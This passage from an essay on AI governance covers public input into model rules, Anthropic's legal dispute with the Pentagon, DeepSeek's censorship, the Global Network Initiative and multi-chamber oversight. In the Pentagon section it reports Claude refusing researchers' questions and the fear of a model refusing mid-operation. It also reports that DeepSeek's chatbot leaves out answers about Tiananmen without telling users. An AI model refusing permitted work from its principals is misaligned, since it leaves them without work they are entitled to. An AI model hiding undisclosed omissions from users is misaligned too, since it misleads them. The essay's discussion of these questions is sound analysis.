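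In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. These figures are about governments, not companies, but they count against any arrangement in which the US government supervises developers on behalf of the rest of the world.

Some developers have asked the public to help write their models' rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The resulting list overlapped by roughly half with Anthropic's own principles. An experimental model that Anthropic trained on the public's list showed less social bias than one trained on the company's list. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights,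 to the list it used for its commercial models.

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with democratic methods. In 2025, it asked about 1,000 people in several countries to judge model answers and compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It adopted some of the changes participants preferred and declined others.

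Public input can therefore change a company's rules, at least a little. But the companies chose the questions and the participants, and decided which answers to accept. Both exercises covered how a model should talk to its users, but not which countries should have access or which organisations should get a powerful model first.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company's right to decline is tested most when it refuses a lawful government customer. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and the two later disagreed about what the military could do with Claude. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used in fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes.

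On 3 March 2026, after talks failed, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon could then bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for it. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, reports that Anthropic claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, but no court has assessed that figure.

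The company challenged the two designations in different courts and got different results. Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* that a federal judge in California called one of them "unlawful retaliation". In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers a risk from "any person". The Washington majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant harm. It also held that the Pentagon had skipped a required procedure but that the error was harmless.

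According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence before the Washington court included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a potential operation would break its terms. The Pentagon feared that soldiers could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

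In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed a rehearing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant one, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

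Neither ruling settles who should decide how the military uses AI. The appeals court let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic as a supplier but did not order the company to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms.

The democratic argument favours the Pentagon because it answers to an elected president and to Congress, whereas Anthropic's managers answer to shareholders. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained in November that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. That is a much wider restriction than the two limits Anthropic describes. If Michael is right, the company was making a large part of military policy.

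One reply is that the American electorate does not include the foreigners against whom the military might use an autonomous weapon, so American voters cannot consent on their behalf. Another is that the Pentagon, unlike an ordinary user, had lawyers, bargaining power and the option of buying from another company, so Anthropic's refusal left the government free to pursue its policy with a different model.

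That second reply holds only if another model is available. OpenAI's policy also forbids mass domestic surveillance, and if every leading developer refused the same use, together they would be making a decision that normally belongs to a legislature. Trained refusals also weaken Anthropic's position, because a model could decline a task in the middle of an operation, whereas a company that declines a contract does so before anyone relies on its product. The company's right to refuse is therefore strongest when it states the limits before the customer signs.

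### Companies that obey a government

The opposite problem arises when a company obeys a government at the expense of users' rights. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". DeepSeek's chatbot avoids questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, whether the user is in Nairobi or Beijing. In September 2025, the US government's testers at CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. CAISI works for a rival government, but anyone can check how the chatbot responds to questions about Tiananmen.

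The arguments for company authority do little to justify DeepSeek's censorship. The student in Nairobi chose the app but could hardly consent to omissions that it did not disclose. DeepSeek is not declining a customer either, since it serves the student but leaves out part of the answer. Compliance with Chinese law makes the censorship legal in China but gives no one in Kenya a reason to accept it. However, DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so others can retrain them. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer the censored questions.

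The American company Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities account information that helped them convict the journalist Shi Tao, who was sentenced to ten years in prison in 2005. Partly in response to such cases, technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors founded the Global Network Initiative in 2008. Its members commit to protecting users' free expression and privacy when governments make demands of them.

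The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* applies these principles to AI companies. A company should judge a government's demand by its legality, legitimacy, necessity and proportionality. If the demand fails the test, the company should interpret it narrowly, challenge it and tell affected users where the law allows. By this standard, DeepSeek would at least have to limit the censorship to China and disclose it. The brief also lists restrictive export controls among the measures that can harm rights, so it would cover the June order. Anthropic obeyed that order but announced it publicly and disputed the reasons for it, as the GNI recommends.

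### What the GNI would require of an AI company

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) checks whether its members keep their promises. Its *Assessment FAQ* describes an independent assessment every two or three years, in which an accredited assessor reviews a company's procedures and a set of real cases. Assessors may not take a job with the company for 12 months afterwards. After each assessment, the GNI's board, which represents companies, civil society, academics and investors, decides whether the company is making "good-faith efforts" that improve over time. The board can demand corrections, place the company under special review or end its membership.

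An AI developer that joined the GNI would have to show an assessor how it handled particular government demands, perhaps including the Pentagon's and the June order. Google and Meta already do this, and completed assessments in 2025 (Anjum 2026, *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report*). The assessments have begun to cover AI. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the GNI's list of companies due for assessment in the 2024–2025 cycle.

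The GNI's test is fairly lenient, and the public sees little of the evidence. The GNI publishes most cases anonymously, and it concedes that its board cannot judge whether a company handled each of thousands of government requests properly. In the first assessments, of Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, companies withheld some information as legally privileged, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014). The GNI also leaves a developer's own restrictions largely alone, so it could ask why Anthropic obeyed the US government but would not give a Kenyan user a say in Anthropic's usage policy.

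### What three chambers would require

The Forest Stewardship Council gives outsiders a say in its rules. Its members vote in three chambers, for environmental, social and economic interests, and each chamber has a third of the votes. Within each chamber, members from richer countries and members from poorer countries each hold half the votes. A motion needs a majority in every chamber, so one backed by all the environmental and social votes but only 45% of the economic votes fails, despite 82% support overall. Therefore, neither timber companies nor campaigners can set the standard alone.

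An AI version might give one chamber to developers and their business customers, another to safety and human rights groups, and a third to users, workers and people whom AI decisions affect. OpenAI would need the agreement of all three to keep its ban on political campaigning, and a campaigner in Ghana could argue for an exception. The company would lose the power to change its policy alone, which would be dangerous in an emergency because a developer that discovers a new jailbreak cannot wait for a vote. The chambers could let the company act at once but require their approval for any restriction that lasts more than a few months.

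It would be harder to decide who belongs in the chambers. The FSC's members choose to join, which is easier for people with money and staff. Groups can also leave when they lose faith in the system, as Greenpeace International did in 2018. AI has around a billion users, and few belong to any organisation that could speak for them about it.

The industry's proposals would share power with fewer people. At the G7 summit in 2026, AI executives offered to share oversight with governments through common standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) calls for including civil society too. Google has proposed a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization, funded by the industry and supervised by a US federal agency, that would set safety standards and oversee audits before release. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts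 as Harm* objects that the regulated companies would fund the body, supply much of its knowledge and sit on its governing board. The board would also have independent members, so the companies might not control it. But the supervisor would be American, and governments such as Kenya's or Brazil's would have no more say over the standards than they have over a company's usage policy today.
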